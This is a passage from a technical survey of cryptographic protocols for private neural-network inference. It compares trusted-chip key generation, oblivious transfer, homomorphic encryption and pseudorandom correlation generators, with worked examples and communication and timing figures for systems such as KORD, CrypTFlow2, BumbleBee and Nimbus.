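If users trust hardware with the data anyway, they could run the whole model inside it. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a throughput loss of only 4 to 8% when they ran a language model on Nvidia H100 GPUs in confidential mode. No secret-sharing system has overhead nearly this low. The argument for the smaller designs is therefore that a simple chip or a thousand lines of code is easier to inspect and defend than an entire GPU and its software. This argument applies best to Otak and KORD, because their hardware only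 prepares keys and does not compute on the data.

### How a pair of chips makes a key

KORD, which Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KORD*, presented in August 2026, gives each of two semi-honest parties a special-purpose chip. At installation, the chips attest to each other and agree on a shared secret. Later, the parties hold shares of the hidden point α and the output value β for which they want a function key. They proceed as follows:

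1. Each party gives its shares of α and β to its own chip, which encrypts them.
2. The parties exchange the encrypted messages and pass them to their chips.
3. Each chip decrypts both messages, adds up the shares, and derives both parties' starting seeds from the shared secret and a counter.
4. Each chip computes the correction words, gives its own party one key and erases the working data.

The exchange takes one round however many bits the input has. For 32-bit inputs, each party sends 8 bytes, while a finished DPF key is 540 bytes. The keys have the same format as a dealer's, so existing software can use them. A hardened version adds 36 bytes to each message to protect it against tampering on the network.

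Peng and colleagues tested the circuit on a programmable chip. The circuit produced 60 correct keys, rejected forged and replayed messages, and ran correctly at up to 214 MHz. An engine that makes both point and comparison keys sustained 4.83 million keys per second on the board. A faster engine that makes only point keys should reach 12.75 million, according to a projection from the circuit layout and a rate formula that the board tests confirmed.

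The figures for a complete inference are partly estimates. One query to ResNet-18, an image classifier, uses about 6.7 million keys. With an ordinary dealer, generating and sending them takes 54.3 seconds on a one-gigabit link, or 82.6% of the total time. Peng and colleagues calculate that KORD cuts this to 1.54 seconds, or 11.9% of the total. They measured the online phase, which takes 11.43 seconds in both cases.

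The estimate leaves out the time to move finished keys from the chip to its host. At full speed, the faster engine would produce 6.9 GB of keys per second, and Peng and colleagues have not built an interface that could carry them. The dealer in the comparison also spent 18.5 seconds generating keys, which a GPU could probably do much faster. Sending the keys would still take the remaining 36 seconds. KORD's most certain advantage is therefore that it sends little data between the parties. Purely cryptographic key generation also needs no dealer, but it was far slower in Peng and colleagues' measurements.

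### Is a design with trusted chips "dealerless"?

Peng and colleagues call KORD "dealerless under a minimal hardware root". No outside organisation handles the masks. The chips run no loadable software and have no network connection of their own, so an attacker needs physical access to them, whereas a dealer's server can be attacked online.

But each chip reconstructs α and β in full and holds the seeds for both parties, so anyone who breaks either chip can obtain both parties' keys and masks. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that KORD "relocates rather than eliminates trust", and Xue and colleagues describe VIGOR-DFA in almost the same words. KORD has no dealer if the term means an outside organisation, but it has two if the term means any place where both parties' masks exist together.

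| Design | What the hardware does | What breaking one device exposes | Basis of the speed figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otak | Generates function keys | No complete keys, if the other vendors' devices hold | Prototype on two clouds |
| STAMP | Computes non-linear layers | Data that the device processes | Prototype |
| DFA | Generates and evaluates function keys | Both parties' masks | Simulation |
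| VIGOR-DFA | Deals, evaluates and checks | Both parties' masks | Model calibrated on DFA |
| KORD | Generates function keys | Both parties' keys and masks | Board tests for the engine, a model for full inference |

The location of the chips also changes who can attack them. With an ordinary dealer, a dishonest server has to persuade or hack an outsider to read the other party's data. With KORD, the server already has the masked values and the chip it needs to open is in its own building, so it needs no accomplice and can take as long as it likes. Peng and colleagues have not tested whether the chip leaks secrets through power use or other physical signals. They note that a party unable to audit or attest the other side's chip has no recourse.

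Resetting a chip's counter can be enough to break privacy, because the chip would then reuse old seeds and encryption pads. KORD needs storage that nobody can roll back, but the prototype protects its counter only within a single session. A buyer should ask for such storage in a finished product, along with independent tests of what a server's owner can extract from the chip inside it.

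## Two parties making their own randomness with oblivious transfer or homomorphic encryption

Two parties can multiply secret numbers without a dealer or a trusted chip by using public-key cryptography. Oblivious transfer (OT) takes little computation but a lot of traffic. Homomorphic encryption (HE), which lets one party do arithmetic on numbers the other has encrypted, has the opposite tradeoff. Most current systems use HE for matrix products and OT for comparisons, and the faster ones take a few minutes to answer one BERT-base query on a good network.

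### Only the cross terms need cryptography

To make a Beaver triple, each party draws its own random shares of a and b. The first party has a₀ and b₀, the second has a₁ and b₁, and neither knows a or b. The first party can compute a₀b₀ alone, and the second can compute a₁b₁. For each of the cross terms, a₀b₁ and a₁b₀, the parties need a protocol that takes one number from each party and gives each party an additive share of the product. Each party then adds its three pieces to get its share of c, the product of a and b.

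In the earlier triple with a = 100 and b = 50, the shares of a were 30 and 70, and the shares of b were 200 and 106. Modulo 256, the local products are 112 and 252, and the cross terms are 108 and 176. Their sum is 648, which reduces to 136 modulo 256, the value of c that the dealer computed.

If the model owner knows the weights W, the parties need only one cross term, X₀W, where X₀ is the client's share of the activations.

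### Multiplying one bit at a time

Niv Gilboa's method uses a series of OTs to compute shares of a cross term. Suppose Alice holds x and Bob holds y, whose bits are y₀, y₁ and so on. Then xy is the sum of yᵢ · 2ⁱx over all bits i. For each bit, Alice draws a random mask rᵢ and offers two messages, rᵢ and rᵢ + 2ⁱx. Bob uses yᵢ as his choice and receives rᵢ + yᵢ · 2ⁱx. Bob's share is the total of what he receives, which equals xy plus the sum of the masks. Alice takes minus the sum of the masks as her share.

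The table shows the method modulo 16, with x = 5 and y = 11, which is 1011 in binary.

| Place value | Bob's bit | Message for 0 (the mask) | Message for 1 | Bob receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 + 5 = 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 + 10 = 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 14 | 14 + 20 = 2 | 14 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 + 40 = 10 | 10 |

Bob's numbers add up to 38, which is 6 modulo 16. Alice's masks add up to 31, so her share is −31, which is 1 modulo 16. The two shares add up to 7, which is 55 modulo 16. Alice does not learn Bob's bits, because OT hides his choices. Bob sees only one message from each pair, and a fresh mask hides what it contains.

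### From 232 gigabytes to 20

With OT extension, a transfer of two messages of ℓ bits costs 128 + 2ℓ bits, according to Rathee, Rathee and colleagues (2020), in *CrypTFlow2*. Gilboa's two messages always differ by an amount Alice knows, so the parties can use a cheaper variant, *correlated OT*. The protocol itself produces the mask, and the cost falls to 128 + ℓ bits. A triple of 64-bit numbers has two cross terms of 64 transfers each, so it costs

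2 × 64 × (128 + 64) = 24,576 bits, or 3,072 bytes.

A dealer sends 8 bytes for the same triple. Without a dealer, the parties would exchange about 232 GB for the 75,497,472 scalar products in the BERT-base layer from the earlier example. This would take 31 minutes on a 1 Gbit/s link.

The parties can shorten the messages by leaving out the last i bits of 2ⁱx, which are always zero. This reduces the average length from 64 bits to 32.5. They can also combine transfers, because each entry of X appears in 768 products and the party that holds it would use the same choice bits in each. They run one OT per bit of the entry and join the 768 messages into one long message, which reduces the number of OTs per cross term from 4.8 billion to 6.3 million.

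By Rathee and colleagues' formula, one cross term for the layer then takes 19.7 GB of communication. Two parties who share both matrices need two cross terms, or about 39 GB, while a client and an owner who knows the weights need only one. The saving is much smaller than the factor of 768 that a dealer saves with a matrix triple, because every product still needs its own message. Compressed OT, which expands short seeds into many transfers, removes most of the 128-bit overhead, but the parties must still send these messages. Shorter numbers help more. Using 32 bits halves the number of transfers and roughly halves the length of each message, so a cross term takes 5 GB.

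### Multiplying under encryption

HE avoids a separate message for each product. Anyone can add two ciphertexts to get an encryption of the sum, or multiply a ciphertext by a known number to get an encryption of the product, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt. A client and a model owner can compute shares of XW in four steps:

1. The client encrypts its share X₀ and sends it to the owner.
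2. The owner adds its own share X₁ and multiplies by W, all under encryption.
3. The owner subtracts a random matrix R and sends back the result.
4. The client decrypts XW − R and keeps it as its share. The owner's share is R.

For example, the client and the model owner can hold the secret 5 as the shares 201 and 60, which add up to 5 modulo 256. To multiply the secret by a weight of 3, the owner adds 60 to the client's encryption of 201, which gives an encryption of 5, and multiplies that by 3 to get an encryption of 15. The owner then subtracts a mask R = 90, and the client decrypts the result as −75, which is 181 modulo 256. The client's new share of 181 and the owner's new share of 90 add up to 271, which is 15 modulo 256. Without the mask, the client would learn the product itself and, after enough queries, the weights.

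The client sends only the encrypted input, and the owner returns only the encrypted result, however many products the owner computes. To make triples in advance, the parties run the same steps on random matrices.

Every ciphertext contains a small random error, and arithmetic makes it larger. If the error grows too large, decryption fails. Refreshing a ciphertext without decrypting it is slow, so most two-party systems avoid it. Instead, the client decrypts at the end of each linear layer and later sends fresh ciphertexts, whose errors are small again.

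### Packing and rotating

A ciphertext in these schemes is a pair of polynomials with thousands of coefficients, so encrypting only one number per ciphertext would waste nearly all of the space. Designers pack many numbers into each ciphertext in one of two ways.

Cheetah, Iron and *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) put the numbers into the coefficients. Multiplying two polynomials then produces inner products. To multiply (2, 3) by (4, 5), write the second vector in reverse:

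(2 + 3T)(5 + 4T) = 10 + 23T + 12T².

The middle coefficient is 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. The other two are not needed, but the owner has to send the whole ciphertext. BumbleBee interleaves the needed coefficients from several such results in one ciphertext, which reduces traffic but takes extra computation.

CrypTFlow2 and BOLT, a 2024 system for transformers, divide each ciphertext into slots, and an operation acts on all slots at once. Multiplying (2, 3) by (4, 5) gives (8, 15). To add the 8 and the 15, the owner has to rotate the list by one place and add the rotated list to the original. Rotations are slow. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.32 milliseconds for a rotation on an Nvidia A100 GPU, 0.36 for a multiplication by known numbers and 0.07 for an addition. Designers therefore try to rotate less often. In CrypTFlow2, the owner adds up all the ciphertexts that need the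 same rotation, then rotates the sum once.

### The same layer with encrypted weights

Because the weights do not change between queries, *Nimbus* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) removes one of the two messages. The owner encrypts the weights once and sends them to the client, who stores them. For each query, the client multiplies its share X₀ by the encrypted weights, subtracts a mask and sends the result to the owner, who decrypts it.

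The traffic for the example layer can be calculated from the size of a ciphertext. The encrypted weights take up 180 MB and use one ciphertext for each of the 768 rows of W, so each ciphertext is about 0.234 MB. A full ciphertext holds 8,192 numbers, so each 8-byte number takes up roughly 30 bytes. The result has 128 rows of 768 numbers. Ten rows fit into one ciphertext, so the client sends 13 ciphertexts, or 3.05 MB, which matches the figure Li, Yang and colleagues report.

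| Method | Traffic for the layer |
|---|---|
| OT, one triple per scalar product | 232 GB |
| OT, batched, both matrices shared | 39 GB |
| OT, batched, owner knows W | 20 GB |
| HE, Iron | 40.2 MB |
| HE, BumbleBee | 6.71 MB |
| HE, Nimbus | 3.05 MB, plus 180 MB once |
| Dealer with a matrix triple | 2.4 MB, plus 9.4 MB once |

The figure for the dealer protocol consists of 0.79 MB from the dealer and 0.79 MB from each party, and the one-off communication is for opening the masked weights. None of the figures includes truncation. For a matrix product, homomorphic encryption sends hardly more data than a protocol with a dealer.

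Homomorphic encryption (HE) is much slower to compute. In *Accelerating Private Large Transformers Inference through Fine-grained Collaborative Computation*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that BOLT's linear layers, which use HE, took 74.5% of the running time on a local network but caused 1.2% of the traffic.

Attention is harder than an ordinary linear layer because it multiplies two secret matrices. The parties can run the protocol once for each cross term, as Chen and colleagues do. Zhu and colleagues instead multiply one ciphertext by another, which takes 2.65 milliseconds, about seven times as long as multiplying a ciphertext by known numbers.

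### Before or after the input arrives

Some systems do this work offline. SecureML's two servers generate triples before they need them. Delphi, a 2020 client–server system, runs the HE step in advance on a random matrix A in place of the input. The client ends up with AW − R and the owner keeps R. When the input X arrives, the owner learns only X − A and computes (X − A)W + R. The two results add up to XW, and the online step involves no encryption.

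Rathee and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-32, a small image classifier. Delphi's linear layers took 15.9 seconds in total but less than 0.1 seconds online. The parties have to repeat the offline work for every query, because A is a mask and can be used only once. Moving work offline therefore helps a server that has idle time, such as at night, but has almost no benefit for one that is busy all day.

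CrypTFlow2, Cheetah, Iron, BOLT and BumbleBee run the cryptography after the input arrives. They need little preparation, so their published times cover nearly the whole job. Nimbus also works online, except that it sends each client the encrypted weights once, which takes 15 GB for BERT-base. The client can reuse these weights for later queries, whereas each dealer-based query to the same model uses up slightly more than 15 GB of function keys per party. Li, Yang and colleagues found that Nimbus becomes more efficient than BumbleBee overall, including the set-up, after about three queries.

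### Comparing numbers with OT

The parties also need the sign of a shared number. Suppose they hold 201 and 60 as shares of 5, modulo 256. The sign bit of the secret is the XOR of the two shares' top bits and the carry from adding their lower seven bits. The lower parts, 73 and 60, produce a carry if their sum is more than 127, or equivalently if 127 − 73 = 54 is less than 60. The first party knows 54 and the second knows 60, so they must compare two private numbers without revealing them, which cryptographers call the millionaires' problem.

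In CrypTFlow2, the parties split both numbers into four-bit blocks, so 54 becomes a high block of 3 and a low block of 6, and 60 becomes 3 and 12. For the low block, the first party lists the answers to "is 6 less than v?" for every v from 0 to 15 and XORs each answer with the same random bit. The second party uses a 1-out-of-16 OT to fetch entry 12. The fetched bit and the random bit are XOR shares of the answer. In the same way, a second bit in each entry gives the parties XOR shares of whether the two blocks are equal.

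To combine two blocks, the parties use the rule

[x < y] = [high x < high y] ⊕ ([high x = high y] AND [low x < low y]).

The AND uses a Beaver triple of single bits, which the parties also make with OT. In the example, the high blocks are equal and the low blocks are 6 and 12. Since 6 is less than 12, there is a carry. The top bits of 201 and 60 are 1 and 0, and XORing them with the carry gives 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0, so the secret is not negative. If the second share is 50 instead, its low block is 2, so there is no carry and the sign bit is 1, which is correct for −5.

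Longer numbers have more blocks, which the parties combine in pairs, so doubling the length adds one round. Larger blocks need fewer transfers but longer lists. For 32-bit numbers, the parties send the least data with seven-bit blocks, but Rathee and colleagues found four-bit blocks faster because they need about a third of the computation, even though they add 30% more traffic.

The new protocol computes a ReLU on 32-bit numbers with 3,298 bits of communication in seven rounds. Earlier systems, including Delphi, used *garbled circuits*, in which one party encrypts a circuit gate by gate and the other evaluates it. Garbled circuits need only two rounds but 32,256 bits. For all the ReLUs in ResNet-50, a large image classifier, the new protocol reduced the time from 136.5 to 16.4 seconds on a local network and from 1,285 to 69 seconds across the Atlantic.

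At 64 bits, the same formula gives at most 1,168 bytes and eight rounds per ReLU. In the drug-scoring system described earlier, the dealer sends about 1,100 bytes to each of two servers, which then exchange 80 bytes in three rounds. OT therefore sends less data in total than a dealer with function keys. But with a dealer, nearly all the data can be sent before the input arrives, and the parties wait for fewer messages afterwards.

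Exact truncation also relies on these comparisons. Dividing a 32-bit number by 2¹² takes 4,310 bits of communication in CrypTFlow2. For the 98,304 results of the example layer, that is 53 MB, about eight times what BumbleBee sends for the matrix product. Truncating after a ReLU instead of before it reduces this, because the parties then know that the number is not negative and can skip one comparison.

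### OT against HE on image classifiers

Rathee and colleagues built both versions of CrypTFlow2 and ran them on the same four-core machines. The local link carried 377 megabytes per second with a 0.3-millisecond round trip, and the transatlantic link carried 40 megabytes per second with an 80-millisecond round trip.

| Network | Linear layers | Local (s) | Transatlantic (s) | Traffic (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
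| SqueezeNet | OT | 44.3 | 293.6 | 26.07 |
| SqueezeNet | HE | 59.2 | 156.6 | 5.27 |
| DenseNet-121 | OT | 371.4 | 2,257.7 | 217.19 |
| DenseNet-121 | HE | 463.2 | 1,124.7 | 35.56 |
| ResNet-50 | OT | 619.4 | 3,611.6 | 370.84 |
| ResNet-50 | HE | 545.8 | 936.0 | 32.43 |

On the slow link, homomorphic encryption (HE) was two to four times as fast as oblivious transfer (OT) for every network. On the fast link, OT was faster for the two networks that need 32-bit numbers. ResNet-50 needs 37 bits to stay accurate, and the extra five bits made OT slower than HE because OT traffic grows with the square of the bit length.

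The HE version also needs more communication for each ReLU. Slot packing requires arithmetic modulo a prime, where a 32-bit ReLU takes 5,288 bits of communication instead of 3,298. BumbleBee and Nimbus avoid this increase by using coefficient packing, which works modulo 2ᵏ.

### Minutes for a small transformer

Zhu and colleagues compare four HE-based systems on BERT-base with 128 tokens and report the times in minutes. BLB is another recent system that combines HE with secret sharing.

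| System | Traffic (GB) | 1 Gbit/s, 0.3 ms | 400 Mbit/s, 4 ms | 100 Mbit/s, 4 ms | 100 Mbit/s, 80 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EncFormer | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| BLB | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| BumbleBee | 5.8 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 11.6 | 21.3 |
| BOLT | 63.6 | 15.5 | 18.5 | 77.9 | 122.7 |

The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. Zhu and colleagues took the figures for the other three systems from the original papers, which used different hardware. For EncFormer, they measured the computation on an A100 GPU and added a calculated network time. The traffic column covers only the online messages of the softmax and GELU protocols. Ciphertexts add about a tenth to EncFormer's figure, and any triples the parties made in advance would add more.

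EncFormer's gains come largely from how it converts between HE and secret sharing. Its ciphertexts hold complex numbers, and earlier systems used only the real part when they converted a ciphertext into shares. Zhu and colleagues use the imaginary part for a second set of values, which halves the data needed for a conversion, from 20.97 MB to 10.49 MB. They also replace softmax, GELU and layer normalisation with more efficient substitutes and retrain the model to suit. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.8% on a sentiment recognition test and from 72.6% to 70.0% on a harder test of logical inference.

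In Nimbus, most of the saving on the non-linear functions comes from simpler approximations. Li, Yang and colleagues observed that the inputs to GELU and to the exponential cluster in narrow ranges, so they fitted low-degree polynomials to those ranges. This also let them use 32-bit numbers for these functions. After retraining, average accuracy over eight language tasks was 0.08 percentage points lower than without encryption. A BERT-base block ran 2.7 to 4.7 times faster than with BumbleBee on two machines with 64 virtual processors each.

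Their counts for one block show where the traffic now arises.

| Part of one block | BumbleBee | Nimbus |
|---|---|---|
| Four linear layers | 55 MB, 8 rounds | 32 MB, 4 rounds |
| Softmax | 354 MB, 70 rounds | 115 MB, 60 rounds |
| GELU | 185 MB, 46 rounds | 53 MB, 24 rounds |

Over the 12 blocks of BERT-base, BumbleBee sends about 7.1 GB in 1,488 rounds and Nimbus sends about 2.4 GB in 1,056 rounds, excluding the attention products and layer normalisation. If each message takes 40 milliseconds to arrive, the rounds alone take about a minute with BumbleBee and 42 seconds with Nimbus.

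Other systems published in 2026 use the same cryptography but try to reduce the amount of computation done with it. *SecDTD* (2026) drops tokens during inference, and *DegreeSpar* (2026) adds a form of structured sparsity to the setting of BOLT and BumbleBee. Large models are still too slow to be practical. BumbleBee takes about eight minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B, according to *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (2026). Even for BERT-base, Zhu and colleagues put the overhead at about 30,000 times the 4.5 milliseconds that an A100 needs without protection.

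The owner can also run the entire neural network under encryption. The client then sends one message and receives one, but the owner has to refresh the ciphertexts during the computation. THOR and Powerformer both work this way. On a local network with the same encryption library, EncFormer was 3.5 times faster than THOR and 1.9 times faster than Powerformer. The gap narrows on slow networks, where EncFormer's communication rounds take longer.

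### What the parties pay for having no dealer

Without a dealer, the client and the model owner avoid both harmful coalitions described earlier. They also do not need to find and pay an outside company or check its random number generator.

In exchange, both sides rely on public-key assumptions. The security of the HE schemes depends on the hardness of *ring learning with errors*, a problem about noisy polynomial equations. OT extension starts from a small number of ordinary OTs. Mann and colleagues note that one common protocol for these builds on Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which a large quantum computer could break. A dealer's triples and function keys need only a pseudorandom generator.

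The difference matters most for data that must stay secret for decades. A model owner who stores a client's ciphertexts can read them if somebody later breaks the encryption. Nimbus also puts the model owner at risk, because the client keeps an encrypted copy of the weights on its disk and can decrypt them if the owner's secret key leaks.

Li, Yang and colleagues note that existing two-party frameworks also require the client to have computing resources similar to the server's, for example 64 virtual processors and 128 GB of memory. A hospital or pharmaceutical company can provide such a machine, but a phone user would have to hand the client's role to someone else's server and trust its operator not to collude with the model owner.

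## Expanding short seeds into correlated randomness

A *pseudorandom correlation generator* (PCG) lets two parties expand two short seeds into a large amount of correlated randomness without exchanging further messages. With a PCG, an oblivious transfer (OT) takes under 3 bits of traffic instead of 128. The savings are smaller for multiplications, because turning OTs into products still takes a message for every bit. Newer generators produce products directly, but they are slow, and cryptanalysts have broken some of the proposed parameters.

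A dealer that compresses its Beaver triples with seeds must still send one share of each c in full. With a PCG, the parties expand this share from a seed too, and they can generate the seeds themselves.

### Two seeds and a silent expansion

*Efficient Pseudorandom Correlation Generators* (Boyle, Couteau et al., 2019) defines a pseudorandom correlation generator (PCG) by two algorithms, Gen and Expand. Gen draws two short, correlated seeds, one for each party. Expand locally stretches a seed into that party's half of the correlated values. Since there is no dealer to run Gen, the parties replace it with a short interactive protocol in which neither sees the other's seed. They can then run Expand whenever they like.

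Two companies could set up their seeds when they sign a contract and expand them the night before the computation. Until then, each stores only kilobytes per partner. An eavesdropper sees too little traffic to tell that a large computation is coming. The companies exchange no messages during the expansion, so a malicious party has none to falsify, and only the set-up and the online phase need protection.

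The guarantee is slightly weaker than with a dealer's random numbers, because each party holds the seed that generates its values. Boyle and colleagues require that a party holding one seed cannot distinguish the other party's values from random values consistent with its own. They also constructed a protocol that is secure with truly random values but insecure with values from a particular PCG. That protocol is artificial, and the usual protocols with an offline phase remain secure with PCG values.

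### From a sparse vector to oblivious transfers

The OT generator first produces correlated OTs. The sender holds one secret string Δ for all transfers and a separate random string w for each transfer, and its two messages are w and w ⊕ Δ. For each transfer, the receiver holds a random choice bit and the message that bit selects.

The receiver first chooses a long vector e of almost all zeros. In a small example, e has eight entries in two blocks of four, with a single 1 in each block. The sender chooses Δ = 1011. The set-up gives the parties seeds that expand into two lists of strings, which agree wherever e is 0 and differ by Δ wherever e is 1. One pair of distributed point function (DPF) keys for each 1 is enough, because the two parties' results cancel everywhere except at the hidden point.

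| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e (receiver only) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sender's string | 0110 | 1100 | 0001 | 1110 | 1111 | 1001 | 1000 | 0101 |
| Receiver's string | 0110 | 1100 | 1010 | 1110 | 1111 | 0010 | 1000 | 0101 |

These are already eight correlated OTs with the entries of e as choice bits, but they are useless because the sender knows that six of the eight bits are 0. The parties therefore compress the lists with a public matrix that specifies which positions to XOR for each output. Both parties apply it to their own strings, and the receiver also applies it to e.

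| Positions combined | Choice bit | Sender's message 0 | Sender's message 1 | Receiver's string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 6 | 0 | 1110 | 0101 | 1110 |
| 2, 3, 8 | 1 | 1000 | 0011 | 0011 |
| 4, 6, 7 | 1 | 1111 | 0100 | 0100 |
| 1, 5, 8 | 0 | 1100 | 0111 | 1100 |

The receiver holds the right message in every row, and its choice bits are now 0, 1, 1, 0.

The two messages in each transfer still differ by the same Δ, so a receiver that learned both messages of one transfer could compute all the others. The parties remove this pattern by hashing every string. *Interflow* (2026), which describes a system for private inference on edge devices, uses the hash π(x) ⊕ x, where π is the AES cipher with a fixed key. The sender then has two unrelated random strings per transfer, and the receiver knows one of them.

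*Efficient Two-Round OT Extension and Silent Non-Interactive Secure Computation* (Boyle, Couteau and colleagues, 2019) simplifies the set-up. The receiver knows where its own 1s are, so the keys need to hide these positions only from the sender, whereas DPF keys hide them from both parties. The sender can hold an ordinary tree of seeds, while the receiver gets a "punctured" version that yields every leaf but one. For the missing leaf, the receiver gets the leaf's value XORed with Δ. One ordinary OT per tree level delivers the punctured tree, and these OTs can run in parallel, so the set-up takes two rounds however many OTs the parties want to generate.

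### Why the choice bits look random

The generator is secure only if the compressed bits look random to the sender, who knows the public matrix and knows that e is sparse. The assumption that they do is a form of the *learning parity with noise* (LPN) assumption. In coding theory the same problem is called syndrome decoding, where the 1s in e are transmission errors and the task is to find them. The toy version offers no security, because e can take only 16 values. In *Stationary Syndrome Decoding for Improved PCGs*, Kolesnikov, Peceny and colleagues (2025) use a vector of 524,288 entries with 176 blocks, which they compress to 262,144 choice bits.

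Most known attacks amount to XORing some of the output bits and checking whether the result is 0 more than half the time. This is the same as XORing the entries of e at certain positions. If those positions make up a fifth of the vector, each 1 in e falls among them with probability 0.2, which multiplies the attacker's advantage by 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. With 176 ones in e, the advantage is about 0.6¹⁷⁶, or 2⁻¹³⁰. This assumes that no attacker can find a combination of outputs that depends on fewer positions, and whether that is true depends on the matrix.

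A completely random matrix would be safest, but multiplying a vector by one takes time proportional to the square of the vector's length. Designers therefore use matrices from error-correcting codes that allow fast multiplication. Some of these codes gave up too much security for speed. In 2023, practical attacks broke Silver, a code published in 2021, because some combinations of its outputs depend on very few positions in the input vector.

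### Less traffic, more computation

Boyle and colleagues estimated in their first paper that a pair of 10-kilobyte seeds would expand into a million OTs in about a second on one processor core. Stored in full, those OTs take 32 MB at the sender and 16 MB at the receiver. The implementation in the second paper sent 1,000 to 2,000 times less data than ordinary OT extension but needed about ten times the computation. It was about five times as fast as ordinary OT extension over a 100 Mbps link.

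Later codes narrowed the computational gap. With the parameters above, Kolesnikov and colleagues measured about 2.8 bits of traffic and 70 nanoseconds per OT, or 14 million OTs per second, with both parties taking turns on one laptop thread. Multiplying by the matrix took three quarters of that time.

Ordinary OT extension is still faster than silent OT on a fast enough network. The reported speeds for CryProt, a research library, are 51.5 million random OTs per second with the ordinary method and 9.5 million with silent OT on the same four-core machine, though in batches of different sizes. But the ordinary method sends 128 bits per OT, so it needs 6.6 Gbit/s to reach that speed. A 1 Gbit/s link can carry only 7.8 million OTs per second, slightly fewer than silent OT produces, and a 100 Mbit/s link can carry 0.78 million. Silent OT is therefore useful on ordinary internet connections but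 matters little inside a data centre.

The batches have to be large, because the set-up requires nearly as much communication for a small batch as for a large one. Kolesnikov and colleagues measured about 30 bits per OT for batches of 16,384, eleven times as many as for batches of 262,144. But large batches take up memory. A vector of 2²⁴ 128-bit strings fills 268 MB, and Kolesnikov and colleagues consider anything longer inefficient. Even much smaller vectors overflow the processor's cache, which slows the matrix multiplication.

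They propose to avoid this trade-off by keeping the noise in the same positions for many batches and drawing fresh values there each time. The parties can then reuse most of the set-up, and traffic falls to about 0.3 bits per OT. This requires a new assumption, *stationary syndrome decoding*, which the same paper introduced and which has had little outside scrutiny. The batches also can't all use the same public matrix, because an attacker could then distinguish the outputs from random once there were more batches than noisy positions.

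### What a product still costs

With ordinary OT extension, a triple of 64-bit numbers takes 128 transfers of 128 + 64 bits each, or 3,072 bytes in total. Silent OT replaces the 128-bit term with about 3 bits, so the transfers take 44 bytes per triple. The 64-bit term remains because the generator's messages are random, while Gilboa's method requires pairs that differ by exactly 2ⁱx, so the sender has to correct every pair.

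In the earlier example modulo 16, with x = 5, Alice's messages for the second bit were 6 and 6 + 10 = 0. Suppose the generator supplies 6 and 13 instead. Alice sends the correction 0 − 13 = 3. Bob, whose bit is 1, holds 13 and adds 3 to get 0. If his bit were 0, he would keep the 6 and ignore the correction. Each correction has the length of the number, so a triple takes

128 × 64 = 8,192 bits, or 1,024 bytes.

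Leaving out the bits that are always zero halves this to 520 bytes. A dealer sends 8.

With silent OT, separate triples for the BERT-base layer used as an example earlier would take 77 GB instead of 232 GB. The batched method would save only about 0.1 GB of its 19.7 GB, because it needs just 6.3 million OTs per cross term. *ORQ* (2025), which describes a system for analysing private databases, cites a newer method that splits a multiplication into several smaller multiplications modulo small primes. The newer method's traffic grows with ℓ log ℓ for ℓ-bit numbers, while Gilboa's grows with ℓ². Homomorphic encryption needs only a few megabytes for the whole layer, so it remains the better choice for matrix products.

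Silent OT is much more useful for comparisons, which work on single bits. A triple of bits takes two random OTs and no long corrections. Boyle and colleagues calculate in the second paper that each party then sends two bits per AND, about 30 times less than in the best earlier protocol. *Interflow* uses silent OT in this way, converting correlated OTs from Yang, Weng and colleagues' *Ferret* (2020) into random OTs for its comparison protocols and into Beaver triples.

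### Generating the products directly

To avoid the corrections, the generator has to output products. It can get them from two sparse vectors, because the table of all products of their entries is also sparse. If each vector has t non-zero entries, the table has t² and can be shared using point functions. However, the parties have to expand the entire table, which would take more than 10¹² steps for a million triples.

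*Ring-LPN* replaces the vectors with polynomials, whose products are much shorter. Multiplying 2T + 5T⁴ by 3T² + T⁷, for example, gives 6T³ + 15T⁶ + 2T⁸ + 5T¹¹, which again has only 2 × 2 terms. The first party draws two sparse polynomials e and e′, the second draws f and f′, and both know a public random polynomial p. They compute

x = pe + e′ and y = pf + f′,

which look random under the ring-LPN assumption. Their product is

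xy = p²ef + p(ef′ + e′f) + e′f′.

The parties use point functions to share the four sparse products ef, ef′, e′f and e′f′, and compute the rest locally because p is public. They then evaluate everything at N fixed points. At each point z, the first party knows x(z), the second knows y(z), and they hold shares of x(z)y(z). Cryptographers call this correlation *oblivious linear evaluation* (OLE). It is the same as one of the cross terms in a secret multiplication, and two OLEs make a Beaver triple.

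The set-up is harder than for OT. Each term's position in ef is the sum of two positions, one known to each party, so neither party knows it and the punctured tree no longer works. Instead, the parties must jointly generate t² pairs of DPF keys. Kolesnikov and colleagues describe this step as very resource-intensive, and expect that reusing positions would greatly reduce the resources needed here too.

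Evaluating the polynomials is also slow, because the usual fast Fourier transform needs many multiplications of large numbers. *Faster Pseudorandom Correlation Generators via Walsh-Hadamard Transform* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a transform that needs only additions and subtractions. Its generator produces 27,000 OLEs per second modulo a 64-bit prime, and the researchers believe it is the first full implementation for arbitrary large primes. At two OLEs per triple, the 75.5 million triples for the example layer would take 93 minutes, three times as long as sending the messages for ordinary OT over a 1 Gbit/s link.

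### Arithmetic modulo 2ᵏ and whole matrices

Most inference protocols work modulo 2ᵏ, where the step from one polynomial to many separate products fails. Recovering a polynomial from its values requires dividing by the differences between the points where it was evaluated. Among any three whole numbers, two differ by an even number, which has no inverse modulo 2ᵏ, so the parties can use at most two points.

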